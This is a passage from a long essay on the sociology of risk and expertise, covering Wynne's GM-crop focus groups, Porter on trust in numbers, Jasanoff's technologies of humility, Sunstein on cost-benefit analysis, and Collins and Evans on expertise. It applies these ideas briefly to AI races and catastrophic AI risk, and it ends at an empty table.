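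This is the most important step in Wynne's argument because it leads from ignorance to upstream questions without appealing to ideology. It also applies to AI races. If faster development causes more surprises, an assessment that takes the speed of AI development as given and estimates the resulting harms leaves out the most important choice, which is how fast to develop AI. Wynne, writing about innovation in general, asked why speed seemed so essential and whether the public should deliberate about it.

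### The PABE focus groups, 1998–1999

In the dispute over GM crops in the late 1990s, many people did ask about purpose. Marris, Wynne and colleagues studied public views in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for the European Commission in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (PABE, 2001). They convened 55 groups, 11 in each country, with 432 participants in total. Three groups in each country met twice, which made 70 two-hour discussions.

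The researchers wanted groups that would disagree. They recruited young professionals, churchgoers, unemployed people, pensioners, parents of young children and country dwellers, among others, and as far as possible excluded people who worked in farming or biotechnology. The moderators did not mention GM crops for the first half-hour in the early rounds, and gave little information when they did. The team also interviewed at least 20 people in each country from companies, ministries, pressure groups and other organisations to learn what they believed about the public.

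To the researchers' surprise, the groups raised much the same concerns in all five countries, and went on raising them as the public controversy grew. Most participants were ambivalent about GM crops. They liked the idea of using less pesticide but doubted that it would happen, and they regarded the industry's promise to feed the world as marketing. They knew little about genetics and relied most on their experience of how regulators and companies had behaved before. They regarded the BSE crisis as typical of official behaviour.

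Marris and colleagues listed twelve questions that came up repeatedly. People asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them and why nobody had told them before the products reached the shops. They wanted to know whether regulators could stand up to large companies, how officials had allowed for what they could not know, and who would answer for any harm. They did not ask for zero risk and took it for granted that science could not predict every effect, but official denial of uncertainty made them suspicious. They wanted labels on GM food partly so that they could boycott it for reasons other than health, and partly so that somebody could trace harmful effects and withdraw the product.

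The stakeholders had a different picture of the public. The researchers collected ten beliefs common among them, which they called myths, including that opponents were ignorant of the science, demanded zero risk and believed whatever the media told them.

### Five deficits and three demands

The belief that opponents are ignorant is the oldest deficit model. In the 1990s it seemed to have strong support, since more than 30 per cent of people in European surveys appeared to think that only GM tomatoes contain genes. In 2000 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, rejected deficit explanations and called for dialogue between scientists and the public. Wynne argued in 2006 that officials had buried the deficit model with much ceremony and then kept reinventing it. He counted five versions, each of which explains mistrust by something the public lacks:

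- knowledge of scientific facts, such as that ordinary tomatoes also contain genes;
- trust in scientists, which more information and openness will restore;
- an understanding of how science works, and in particular that it cannot offer certainty;
- an understanding that "real" science has no ethical responsibility for its uses;
- knowledge of the benefits, such as GM crops that will feed the hungry.

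Wynne disputed the claim that the public misunderstands how science works, and took his example of it from Robert May, the British government's chief scientific adviser. In 1999 May read *Uncertain World*, a report on focus groups that Wynne and others had run in Britain in 1996, before GM food became a national controversy, and called it remarkably prescient. A year later May said in a lecture that the public wrongly expected life to be free of risk, and that schools gave the false impression that science deals in certainties. Wynne replied that this demand for zero risk was largely a myth, though he granted that tabloid headlines sometimes express it. He also thought that someone who distrusts an institution may reasonably want to leave it no discretion, and that officials can easily mistake this for a demand for zero risk.

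Wynne argued in a 2001 article that even officials who recognised ethical concerns did so only in forms that suited them, and so alienated people further. They treated ethics as a private and emotional matter, such as a fear of "playing God", whereas many people had the more political complaint that commercial priorities were steering what companies and ministries presented as basic science. *Risk as globalizing ‘democratic’ discourse* (Wynne, 2005) examined how talk of risk frames citizens themselves.

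Wynne summed up what people in the focus groups wanted as three demands, and noted that those who made them did not usually want to stop the technology. They wanted institutions to admit that they could not foresee every effect. They wanted an accountable plan for dealing with surprises, and their view of such a plan depended on whether they trusted whoever would run it. They also wanted a public debate about the interests, purposes and expectations that drove the innovation.

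Governments have found the demand for a debate on purposes the hardest to meet. In 2004 the British government promised debate "upstream", early in a technology's development, so that public scepticism would not hold the technology back later. But the debate was to cover ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts. Wynne observed that citizens could discuss a technology's effects earlier, but still not why anybody was developing it. Also in 2004, the European Commission called for early dialogue on nanotechnology to address safety concerns, "real or perceived". Wynne was still quoting that phrase in 2025 as a sign that little had changed. He counts public controversies as "uninvited" attempts to raise the questions that official consultations leave out. He credits only one law, Norway's Gene Technology Act from the 1990s, with addressing purposes, needs and alternatives.

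### Testing the claim

Focus groups show what people say when they have time to talk, but not how common those views are. Marris and colleagues stated that their 432 participants were not a statistically representative sample, and in Germany and Spain all the groups came from a single region. The design may also have encouraged some of the answers. The team drew its early themes, which included distrust of officials and a feeling of powerlessness, largely from *Uncertain World*, and built the last round of discussions around scepticism towards institutions and the tension between social need and private interests. In the first main round, moderators presented typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group to learn what participants thought of such bodies, so it is not surprising that people talked about institutions. The similarity between countries may reflect shared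 experience, as the researchers believed, but using the same discussion script could also have produced some of it.

People in Spain, where the controversy over GM crops was mild, asked much the same questions as people in France, where it was fierce. This is another problem for the ambitious part of Wynne's claim, because unanswered questions cannot by themselves explain the difference. Marris and colleagues accepted this and attributed the intensity of a controversy mainly to how easily people can organise. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Wynne can interpret protest as alienation and silence as alienation not yet expressed. The best answer to this worry is *Uncertain World*, which found the concerns in Britain before the protests began.

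Surveys support part of the argument. *Biotechnology and the European public*, a report on the Eurobarometer survey of November 1999, found widespread and growing opposition to GM food but continued support for medical uses of biotechnology. Where people saw moral difficulties or no real benefit, they were generally unwilling to accept the risks they perceived. So people in a large sample also cared about what the technology was for, but they weighed this against its risks.

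At least five of the twelve questions that Marris and colleagues listed from the focus groups also concern possible harm, including whether anyone had seriously assessed the risks and the long-term consequences. Many organised opponents went further and disputed the safety of GM crops, warning of unpredictable and perhaps catastrophic environmental damage. Officials who gave these people evidence about safety were answering a question they had asked. Wynne is right that risk assessment cannot settle whether a country needs a new crop, but many people wanted a better and more candid risk assessment as well as a debate about need.

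The most direct challenge to Wynne comes from research on what people know about science. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. It found that people who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general, even after controlling for other factors that might explain the link. The relationship varied little between cultures. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 worldwide survey and found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries.

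The link between knowledge and favourable attitudes is less dependable for particular technologies, which are what people usually argue about. Allum and colleagues reviewed earlier work in which better-informed Britons were less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study, people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or against it, so knowledge may sometimes strengthen opinions without making them more favourable.

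Wynne answers that he never denied public ignorance. Everyone is ignorant of most science, including scientists outside their own fields, and most people readily admit it. He objects to using this ignorance to explain why people oppose a particular policy. The surveys are largely compatible with that, since a small correlation between knowledge and attitudes to science in general does little to explain why someone objects to GM maize. But he also stated flatly that ignorance is not a cause of mistrust, and focus groups cannot establish this. The correlation holds in nearly every country, which is at least a reason to think that knowledge has some effect.

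If so, the effect is probably not large enough to explain the dispute over GM food. European opposition grew during the late 1990s, and Europeans' knowledge of biology is unlikely to have declined over the same period. A defender of the deficit model could reply that poorly informed people are easier to alarm. PABE included a modest test of this, because the researchers recruited one group in each country from people with a high level of scientific education. Those 37 people raised much the same concerns as the other participants.

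## Porter on numbers and Jasanoff on hubris and humility, 1995–2003

Wynne described officials who answered questions about purpose with estimates of danger, but he said less about why they found numbers so attractive. Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professionals adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them. A trusted expert can simply give an opinion, but one suspected of favouritism has to show that anyone following the same rules would have reached the same answer.

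Porter restated the argument a year later in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), using income tax to illustrate it. A tax office could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, but most would find reasons why their share was small. It could let wise officials decide what each person owes, but people would soon suspect the officials of abusing their power. So the tax office writes rules, accountants look for loopholes, and the office writes more rules. The rules are there so that nobody can accuse the office of making the amount up, even though no one has found a formula for the just amount.

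Porter sees calculating by rule as a sign of weakness. He suggests that an elite consists of people who may use their own discretion in matters of public interest, which excludes professions that must follow a formula. Critics of cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses, usually in money, often complain that it lets economists take over political decisions. Porter partly agrees, since governments did adopt the method to contain or bypass public debate. But he thinks economists got so close to power only because everyone assumed they added nothing of their own. His argument applies to numbers that come from public rules, so it doesn't cover most personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

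### Actuaries, state engineers and dams

Some life insurance companies in Victorian Britain collected premiums for years and then failed before they could pay claims. Parliament asked actuaries how the government could tell whether a company was sound. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes Porter's account of their testimony. Actuaries from reputable companies replied that no fixed procedure would work, and that rules imposed by the state might only produce "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician just out of university who knew nothing about selling life insurance.

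The actuaries kept their discretion. Their case for it was reasonable, but it also suited them. Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, noted in his 1997 review, *In Numbers We Trust*, that they also wanted to spare the public the alarm that too much openness might cause, and that they proposed to settle matters privately with the government.

American accountants made much the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders said that accountancy was an art of interpretation and figures alone often mislead. But federal regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. As a result, a company's published accounts can be legal and thoroughly misleading, and its auditors will seldom give an opinion on whether the company is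 in good health.

France offers the best test of the theory, because its state engineers were both highly numerate and secure. If skill with numbers were enough to make people calculate by rule, these engineers should have been the first to do it. The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, which built the country's roads and bridges, also advised on which railways to fund. Cost-benefit analysis has roots in its nineteenth-century debates about how to measure public utility, especially the work of the engineer Jules Dupuit, as Poinsot explains in *Jules Dupuit (1804–1866)*. Yet the engineers successfully resisted pressure to turn their judgment into rules that anybody could apply. According to Rob Hagendijk, who reviewed *Trust in Numbers* and its reception in 1999, Porter attributes this to their position as a professional elite inside a centralised state.

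The US Army Corps of Engineers was the first to use cost-benefit analysis routinely. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, as Porter recounts in the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Many members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps wanted dams and harbours for their own districts, so they asked few hard questions. In 1936 a flood-control act required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Even then, the Corps explained its methods in detail only when powerful opponents attacked them.

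Private utilities thought the government should not sell electricity from public dams, and railway companies had the same objection to public canals. At congressional hearings, however, they mostly attacked the Army Corps of Engineers' calculations. The utilities complained that the Corps had overvalued its electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. The railways questioned its forecasts of freight traffic and the interest rate it had assumed. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its decisions as a matter of professional judgment.

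Rival agencies did more damage. The Corps, which handled flood control, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the job to whichever agency's purpose accounted for more of the benefits, but each agency measured benefits in its own way and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than ten years. To prevent another, the Bureau of the Budget pushed the agencies towards uniform methods, and the agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply them. Economists therefore arrived late to a method that engineers had developed under attack. Porter (2007) returned to this history in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*.

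The AEC fits this pattern fairly well. In 1957 it polled experts about reactor accidents, and in the 1970s it paid for Rasmussen's calculation. By then many people had come to doubt an agency that promoted the reactors it regulated. If that is right, officials may impose risk numbers on a public that wants to talk about something else, but they also produce them because outsiders, sometimes including the public, will not take their word.

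An agency can adopt a good method for defensive reasons, so Porter's history does not show that the numbers are bad. Drug regulators favoured statistical trials partly because they could not easily defend their own discretion to doctors and manufacturers, and these trials have kept many useless drugs off the market. Porter doubts that decisions usually improve when rules replace judgment, but he does not idealise judgment. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, he said that rules enforce "a kind of equality". He imagined a welfare system in which a few officials handed out benefits according to their own sense of need. Even without ill will, they would probably favour people near to them, and people who seemed different would suffer most.

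Informal judgment failed in Britain during the BSE crisis, a failure Ravetz blamed largely on official complacency. The government had not even built a database of affected cattle and herds. Ravetz contrasted Britain's closed, informal style of regulation with the open, adversarial American style. Jasanoff later studied this difference under the name "civic epistemology", meaning the ways a nation's public tests and accepts knowledge.

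### Three limits of prediction

Jasanoff cited *Trust in Numbers* when she introduced the phrase "technologies of hubris" in 2003. The phrase refers to predictive methods, such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling, that governments use to reassure the public and to keep science and industry running. Porter had explained why officials adopt such methods, but Jasanoff was more concerned with how their use affects public debate, and she described three limits of the methods.

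The first is "peripheral blindness" towards uncertainty. Analysts concentrate on what they know, so well-defined and immediate dangers get more attention than vague and distant ones. The skill of the analysis gives readers the impression that it covers everything. Rasmussen's total for reactor accidents, which left out sabotage, is a good example. Climate models are a poor example because they deal with a distant and uncertain danger, which governments would plan for much less without them.

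Second, predictive methods pre-empt political discussion. People who cannot put their case in the experts' terms struggle to be heard, and claims of objectivity hide the experts' own judgments. Experts also decide where the technical part of a question ends, and the public cannot review that decision. Jasanoff had studied the American advisory committees that define such things as the "maximally exposed person", the imaginary individual whom a limit on air pollution must protect. Someone has to decide how near the factory this person lives, because measurement alone cannot settle it.

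Porter's accounts of the Kings River and the hearings on public dams support Jasanoff's argument more strongly than anything in her own paper. The utilities objected to public ownership but ended up arguing about the hours when people use electricity. They could afford experts to make that argument, which would have been harder for a family whose farm lay on the planned reservoir site.

The third limit she describes is that analysts struggle to absorb criticisms of their starting assumptions. Toxicologists had refined their techniques for decades but still assumed that people are exposed to one chemical at a time, the flaw Beck had found in safety limits. Some chemicals are more harmful in combination. Jasanoff thought analysts ignored combined exposure because it was too messy to calculate, and that decision-makers then treated it as irrelevant.

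Her other example is Bhopal. In December 1984 an American-designed chemical plant in the Indian city released methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The chemical industry then made many improvements to its internal accounting and risk communication. But nobody developed a method for assessing the danger of moving a technology from one industrial culture to a very different one, although the need for one was arguably the main lesson.

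Both examples need qualification. In 1996 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way, and in 2002 the agency published such an assessment for a large family of insecticides. After Bhopal, Congress required American factories to disclose the toxic chemicals they store and release. Risk analysts can therefore change their assumptions, but in both cases Congress had to require the change. This is consistent with Jasanoff's view that challenges from outside the frame rarely succeed through analysis alone.

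### Four questions for a humbler method

Jasanoff wanted governments to develop "technologies of humility", institutional habits for dealing with what nobody can predict or control. She proposed four focal points, each with a question.

Framing concerns what the purpose is. If officials define a problem too narrowly, their solution will be too narrow as well. Someone who believes that violence is genetic, for example, may never look for social causes that a government could change. Few governments have any systematic way to revise their original definition.

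Vulnerability concerns who will be hurt. Risk analysts do distinguish groups, such as children or people with a genetic susceptibility, but their categories are mostly biological, and they treat the people in them as passive. History, place and social ties also affect how well people cope with a disaster. In Cumbria, a farm's position on the hill decided whether the sheep ban meant ruin or a profit, and a table of radiation doses would not have included that. Jasanoff wanted people to take part in analysing their own vulnerability.

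Distribution concerns who benefits, a question governments have repeatedly backed away from. The European Union briefly considered, then dropped, a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology that would have added a product's social and economic effects to the usual tests. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably had a duty to study such effects. Ethics committees have become more common, but Jasanoff thought governments often bring them in at the end to reassure the public.

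Cost-benefit analysis has difficulty showing how AI redistributes income, because it counts a pure transfer of money as neither a gain nor a loss. When AI replaces a worker, the lost wages and the employer's saving cancel out, unless the economist reports them separately or gives more weight to poorer people's gains and losses.

The last focal point is learning, or the question of how we can know. People may agree that something failed and still disagree about why. Union Carbide, the American company whose Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, blamed sabotage by a worker, while many others blamed neglected safety equipment. Jasanoff recommended that societies compare such explanations in public, including those of people without power, instead of looking for a single cause.

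These questions are sensible, though Jasanoff called them "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force". She said that they should complement prediction, and she did not propose to abolish risk assessment.

Jasanoff also acknowledged the limits of public participation. Citizens may lack the knowledge or money to use their opportunities to participate, or may arrive too late to suggest an alternative. A one-off citizens' conference has little lasting influence. If officials hold the discussion entirely in the language of risk assessment, they may leave no room for radical criticism. And none of these arrangements reached the decisions companies make while designing a product.

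Disclosure can make a conflict worse because, as Jasanoff argues, it often gives each side material for attacking the other's case. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a last-minute amendment to a spending bill to give the public access to data from publicly funded research. He wanted the data behind Harvard's "Six Cities" study of fine particles in the air, which the EPA had used to justify a strict new limit. An independent team reanalysed the Harvard data and broadly confirmed the results in 2000, which settled part of the factual question but did not end the fight over the limit.

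Jasanoff promised that participation would produce richer deliberation without hardening people's positions if it paid attention to the four focal points. The paper gives no evidence for this, and her best case of citizens questioning a technology's purpose was a hard-fought campaign. In 1998 an American seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would stop farmers saving seed for the following year. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the firm, a small activist group named the technique "Terminator", after the film, and organised a worldwide protest. Monsanto backed down. Jasanoff called this a popular form of technology assessment, which is fair, but the campaign involved little deliberation.

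### The defence of cost-benefit analysis

Risk analysts had good reasons to keep calculating. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that governments respond to temporary fears and so produce "hysteria and neglect", spending heavily on dangers that frighten people and ignoring others that kill more. He estimated that a "cost-benefit state" could save many thousands of lives and billions of dollars.

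In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein thought cost-benefit analysis more plausible as a remedy for predictable mistakes in thinking than as a way to prevent waste, which is the usual argument for it. People judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example. They adopt a fear because others seem to hold it, or because they don't want to seem callous, so a fear can spread through a whole country without new evidence. They see the benefits of a measure and overlook its costs, and they consider cases one at a time. An official who has to write down the costs, the benefits and the number of lives at stake is less likely to make these mistakes, and can point to the analysis when a lobby applies pressure.

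This is a serious objection to relying on deliberation. Suppose that cleaning up a waste site would cost $100 million and prevent one death, and that spending the same money on safer roads would prevent twenty. Frightened parents will speak at a public meeting near the waste site, but the twenty drivers won't, because nobody knows who they will be. A calculation is one of the few ways to take their lives into account.

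In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) used case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis to argue that America's campaign to reduce risks was often "at war with itself" because measures against one danger created others. Equipment that removes pollution from the air may leave hazardous solid waste, and a ban on one chemical may lead manufacturers to use something worse. Graham and Wiener called the original danger the target risk and the new one the countervailing risk, and wanted regulators to weigh both. Jasanoff named their book as a pre-eminent example of the calculating approach she opposed, but they shared her complaint about analysts who study one danger at a time. Unlike her, they offered a procedure for doing better.

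Both political parties found these arguments useful. Graham ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President George W. Bush, and Sunstein ran it under President Barack Obama. Environmental groups were more suspicious of risk analysis, which officials had adopted to overcome distrust. Daniel Esty writes in *What's the Risk in Risk?* that the head of the EPA under President Clinton removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental leaders, who believed that risk analysis slowed regulation.

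Porter's history gives Sunstein some support. Before 1936 Congress approved dams largely as favours, whereas afterwards someone at least had to show that a dam was worth building. But the agencies' calculations also tended to favour their own missions, so the use of numbers limited lobbying but did not end it.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who reviewed Sunstein's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, also defended cost-benefit analysis as necessary for rational decisions, and pointed out that less transparent alternatives are no easier for a democracy to control. But she objected that Sunstein treated it as sufficient. In her reading, he thought it irrational to demand spending on industrial pollution, which he said kills 60,000 Americans a year, but not on programmes to improve diet and exercise. She replied that people have a right to choose their own diet, but a company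 has no right to impose its waste on them. She added that experts without data on how often something happens are as prone to error as anyone else, as research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown. Most hazardous materials have never been tested, so analysts have to rely on models.

Sunstein's argument about mistakes in thinking gives governments an excellent reason to count deaths and costs before they act. It does not show that they should then choose the option with the largest net benefit, since somebody can know all the figures and still think it unfair to put a dump beside a poor neighbourhood. The risk analysts' reply is also weakest on the question of purpose, because an analyst can compare only the options that someone has put forward. AI companies that defend their speed by pointing to less careful rivals are describing a countervailing risk in Graham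 and Wiener's sense. That risk may well be real, but the companies are taking the race for granted.

Jasanoff does not say what a government should do when the answers to her questions conflict, for instance when a new crop would help poor farmers abroad but most consumers at home see no need for it. Citizens may discuss the purpose of the crop for a year and still disagree. A minister then has to decide, and will probably ask for an estimate of the costs and benefits.

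### Seven questions about experts

Jasanoff returned to the problem in an August 2026 interview with Olivia Farrar, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*. She accepted that experts can sometimes settle matters among themselves. If physicists discover a new subatomic particle, it may be enough for their close-knit community to be satisfied with the answers to its own questions. On matters that affect everyone, such as infectious disease, people may want more lay involvement, longer deliberation and more openness.

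Jasanoff listed seven questions to ask when deciding where a process should fall between experts only and a referendum. Who set the experts' questions? Who claims to be an expert, on what authority, and using what evidence? Who oversees or criticises the experts? Can people with opposing views put their case, and how do the participants settle disagreements?

These questions are more practical than the four focal points, because a journalist could find the answers to most of them. The AEC set the questions for Rasmussen's study and chose its director, and the Lewis group provided independent criticism only after publication. Jasanoff's questions are also narrower than the focal points, since only the first concerns framing and none is about who benefits. Before using them, somebody has to decide whether a matter is more like a particle or more like an epidemic. In 1975 many nuclear engineers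 would have called reactor safety a matter for specialists, while their opponents would have said it concerned everybody who lived near a reactor.

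## The dispute over who counts as an expert, 2002–2008

Jasanoff's questions about experts are useful only if people can tell who the experts are, and by 2002 STS had made that harder. Since the early 1970s, STS researchers had argued that experiments and theories alone do not settle scientific disputes, and that scientists also rely on trust, reputation and everyday judgment. If scientists have no special access to the truth, it is unclear why a minister should prefer their advice on beef or vaccines to anybody else's. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, thought their field had no good answer. Collins had helped create the problem with his studies of how physicists argued over gravitational waves, ripples in space that were then extremely hard to detect.

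Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, divided the history of their field into three waves. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists took the authority of science for granted. The second, constructivism, showed that people without scientific qualifications could have something to contribute, which gave governments a reason to consult them. But constructivists never said how far participation should go, which Collins and Evans called the Problem of Extension. They admitted that this was an academic worry, because in practice officials still excluded too many people, but thought that a good argument for admitting some people should also show where to stop.

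Some of Collins and Evans's colleagues replied that experts can be identified only in hindsight. This is little help to governments, which usually have to decide before scientists agree. Collins and Evans therefore proposed treating expertise as something real that people acquire through long experience, with or without a certificate.

### Two kinds of expertise

Contributory expertise is the ability to practise a specialism well enough to add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently with a specialism's practitioners without being able to practise it. Collins and Evans drew the distinction from their own work, since a sociologist who studies physicists learns to discuss their detectors but rarely helps to build one. They also described "referred" expertise, such as that of a project manager who has never worked in the field but has done research in a similar one.

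Under this scheme, scientists do not count as experts outside their own specialties, so a chemist has no more standing than a shopkeeper on a question about reactors. Collins and Evans also thought that scientists outside a dispute tend to be more certain about it than the specialists, because they learn about it from summaries that leave out most of the doubts.

Many readers had taken Wynne's study of the Cumbrian sheep farmers as proof of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans rejected the phrase because a layman is by definition not an expert. They saw the farmers and the scientists as two small groups of specialists, though the farmers had no certificates. The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, but they could not put it in the scientists' language, and the scientists made little effort to learn theirs. The two groups could have communicated if either had learned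 the other's language, or if an intermediary such as a Greenpeace scientist, or Wynne, had translated. AIDS activists in San Francisco had more success with medical researchers, but only after they had learned the language of clinical trials.

Collins and Evans used a thought experiment to separate knowledge from rights. If a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have owned the sheep and had every right to a say in what happened to them, but they would have known nothing about sheep.

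Collins and Evans divided a decision into a political phase and a technical phase. In the political phase, people take part because the outcome affects them, and they can vote, answer a survey or send a lawyer. In the technical phase, they take part because they have relevant knowledge, and they must do so in person, since nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf. Politics also influences the technical phase. The historian Steven Shapin found that anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw features in the brain that matched their position in local politics. Collins and Evans accepted this finding but denied that the anatomists should therefore have consulted the local politicians.

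Collins and Evans's theory sometimes implies that the public should participate less. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that anyone still unconvinced never would be. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel designed to prevent fires. The plane burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists disagreed with both conclusions. The electricity board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, and either could have made the collision worse if left in place. In the airliner test, a steel pylon had entered one of the engines, and some passengers could have escaped the fire. Collins and Evans thought that experts, including those working for environmental groups,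 should have interpreted the tests before anyone invited the public to judge them. Their argument is persuasive about the tests, but viewers could not have learned from a crash whether Britain should produce spent fuel in the first place.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans later looked for evidence that people can master the language of a specialism without practising it. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), they began in 2004 with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. They adapted the parlour game behind the Turing test, in which a judge questions hidden players and tries to identify the impostor.

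Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes an experiment in which judges with normal colour vision questioned two people, one with normal vision who answered honestly and one who was colour-blind and pretended not to be. The judges could not tell them apart. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about red and green, so they learn to talk the same way. Colour-blind judges were much better at catching people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind, because few people grow up surrounded by talk of colour-blindness.

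Collins also tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist by answering technical questions in writing. Nine physicists compared his answers with a real specialist's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the specialist. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* explains that Collins and Evans equate interactional expertise with fluency in a group's language.

The experiments support the claim that people can talk fluently about a practice without being able to do it. For example, a colour-blind person may talk faultlessly about colour but be unable to sort red wires from green ones. The experiments were small, however, and did not test whether a fluent outsider gives good advice.

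### Who decides what is technical?

The journal that published the third-wave paper printed replies the following year. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff (2003) objected that Collins and Evans had mistaken the purpose of public participation. She argued that citizens participate in part to challenge the questions officials put to experts, and that searching for uncertified experts does not do this. Jasanoff and Simmet later held in *No Funeral Bells* that choosing which facts matter for a political decision is itself a value judgment.

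Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, attacked "propositionalism", the assumption that public disputes about technology are about whether some statement is true. The fullest version of the argument is in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (Wynne, 2008), a reply to the STS scholar Darrin Durant. Wynne distinguished knowledge that lacks evidence from knowledge that has nothing to do with what people are worried about. In this argument, specialists are the better judges of evidence, but relevance depends on what the problem is, and no specialism covers that. Wynne therefore held that every citizen is qualified to help decide what a public issue is about. The philosopher Martin Kusch had taken this to mean that any citizen could judge the likelihood of a reactor explosion, which Wynne denied claiming.

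Durant argued that Wynne had replaced the old division between knowledgeable experts and ignorant laypeople with one between thoughtful laypeople and unthinking experts. Wynne answered that the difference comes from power, because people who have to live with an institution's decisions tend to question their own assumptions, while people who speak for the institution tend not to. One Cumbrian farmer, whose brother worked at Sellafield, talked openly about being torn between neighbours who depended on the plant and farming friends who blamed it. Wynne's explanation is plausible, but Wynne drew it from disputes in which officials were defending a position, and it may not hold elsewhere.

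European regulation of GM crops, a case Wynne described to Antonsen and Nilsen in 2013, shows how much can depend on where officials draw the line between technical and political questions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risk of each new crop for the European Commission, and it chose ordinary intensive farming as its basis for comparison. A GM crop may look harmless next to intensive farming and damaging next to ecological methods, and no experiment can show which comparison is right. EFSA also treated Europe as a single environment. Austria, which has many organic farms that GM pollen could contaminate, disagreed on scientific grounds. The Commission then drafted a law that would let countries refuse an approved crop, but only for non-scientific reasons, thereby treating Austria's objection as political without answering it. The European Parliament voted to admit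 scientific reasons as well. The law that the European Union passed in 2015 lets countries cite reasons such as land use and economic effects, provided that these do not conflict with EFSA's risk assessment.

Organisers of public consultations had drawn a similar line between scientific and policy issues. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, examined five official exercises on farm biotechnology held in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain between 1987 and 2003, and found that some participants objected to this separation. Levidow concluded that the exercises partly held governments to account for how they regulated GM crops, but not for the decision to promote them. The study relies mostly on other people's accounts of the events, including the organisers'.

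Collins and Evans answered the first critics in the same issue, in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). Collins, Weinel and Evans conceded more in a later paper, *Politics of the Third Wave and Elective Modernism*, which admitted to a "political vacuum" at the heart of the original. They now said governments should ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, expose the answers to as much scrutiny as possible, and then make a decision, which is always political. They also said a good society should deliberately choose scientific values, even though nobody can prove that science is a superior kind of knowledge.

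This settles who should make the final decision but not who chooses the technical questions, which was the point of the objection. Collins and Evans had already noted in their 2002 paper that scientists working on GM crops or BSE may not have been given the questions that worry the public. They treated this as a reason to add a political phase, whereas Wynne thought it showed that politics was already part of the technical phase.

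Wynne's argument is less useful when people agree on the question. When Collins and Evans were writing, some British parents were refusing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of an alleged link with autism. Those parents wanted to know whether the vaccine was safe for their children, and almost no scientists believed in the link. Someone advising them needed a reason to trust the specialists, and Collins and Evans's third wave provides one.

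### Sorting the questions about AI catastrophe

The following analysis extends Collins and Evans's argument to catastrophic AI risk. They did not write their categories for that purpose and might not accept the extension.

Nobody has contributory expertise in an AI catastrophe, because nobody has caused, stopped or lived through one, but some people have it in parts of the subject. Engineers who train large models know how training goes wrong, security specialists know how intruders get into a network, and virologists know how hard it is to grow a dangerous virus. Structural risk makes other kinds of expertise relevant too. Diplomats who have negotiated arms treaties know something about races, and translators have seen job displacement firsthand. The translators are probably the nearest equivalent of the sheep farmers in Brian Wynne's Cumbrian study.

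Rasmussen's team could rely on engineers who had designed the reactors and knew how the parts fitted together. People have at best referred expertise, meaning experience of something similar, in how the parts of an AI catastrophe would combine. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of extinction may be a specialist on one step in the argument and a well-informed citizen on the next.

In their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans contrasted disputes that laboratories will probably settle in time, such as whether BSE causes a human disease, with "reflexive historical" sciences, which deal with a unique course of events that human decisions will alter. Their main example was global warming. They did not expect specialists to agree in the foreseeable future, and they wanted experts on politics and society to join the technical phase. Forecasts of an AI race fit this description well, because governments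 may read them and change course.

| Question about AI | Phase | Where people can dispute the line |
|---|---|---|
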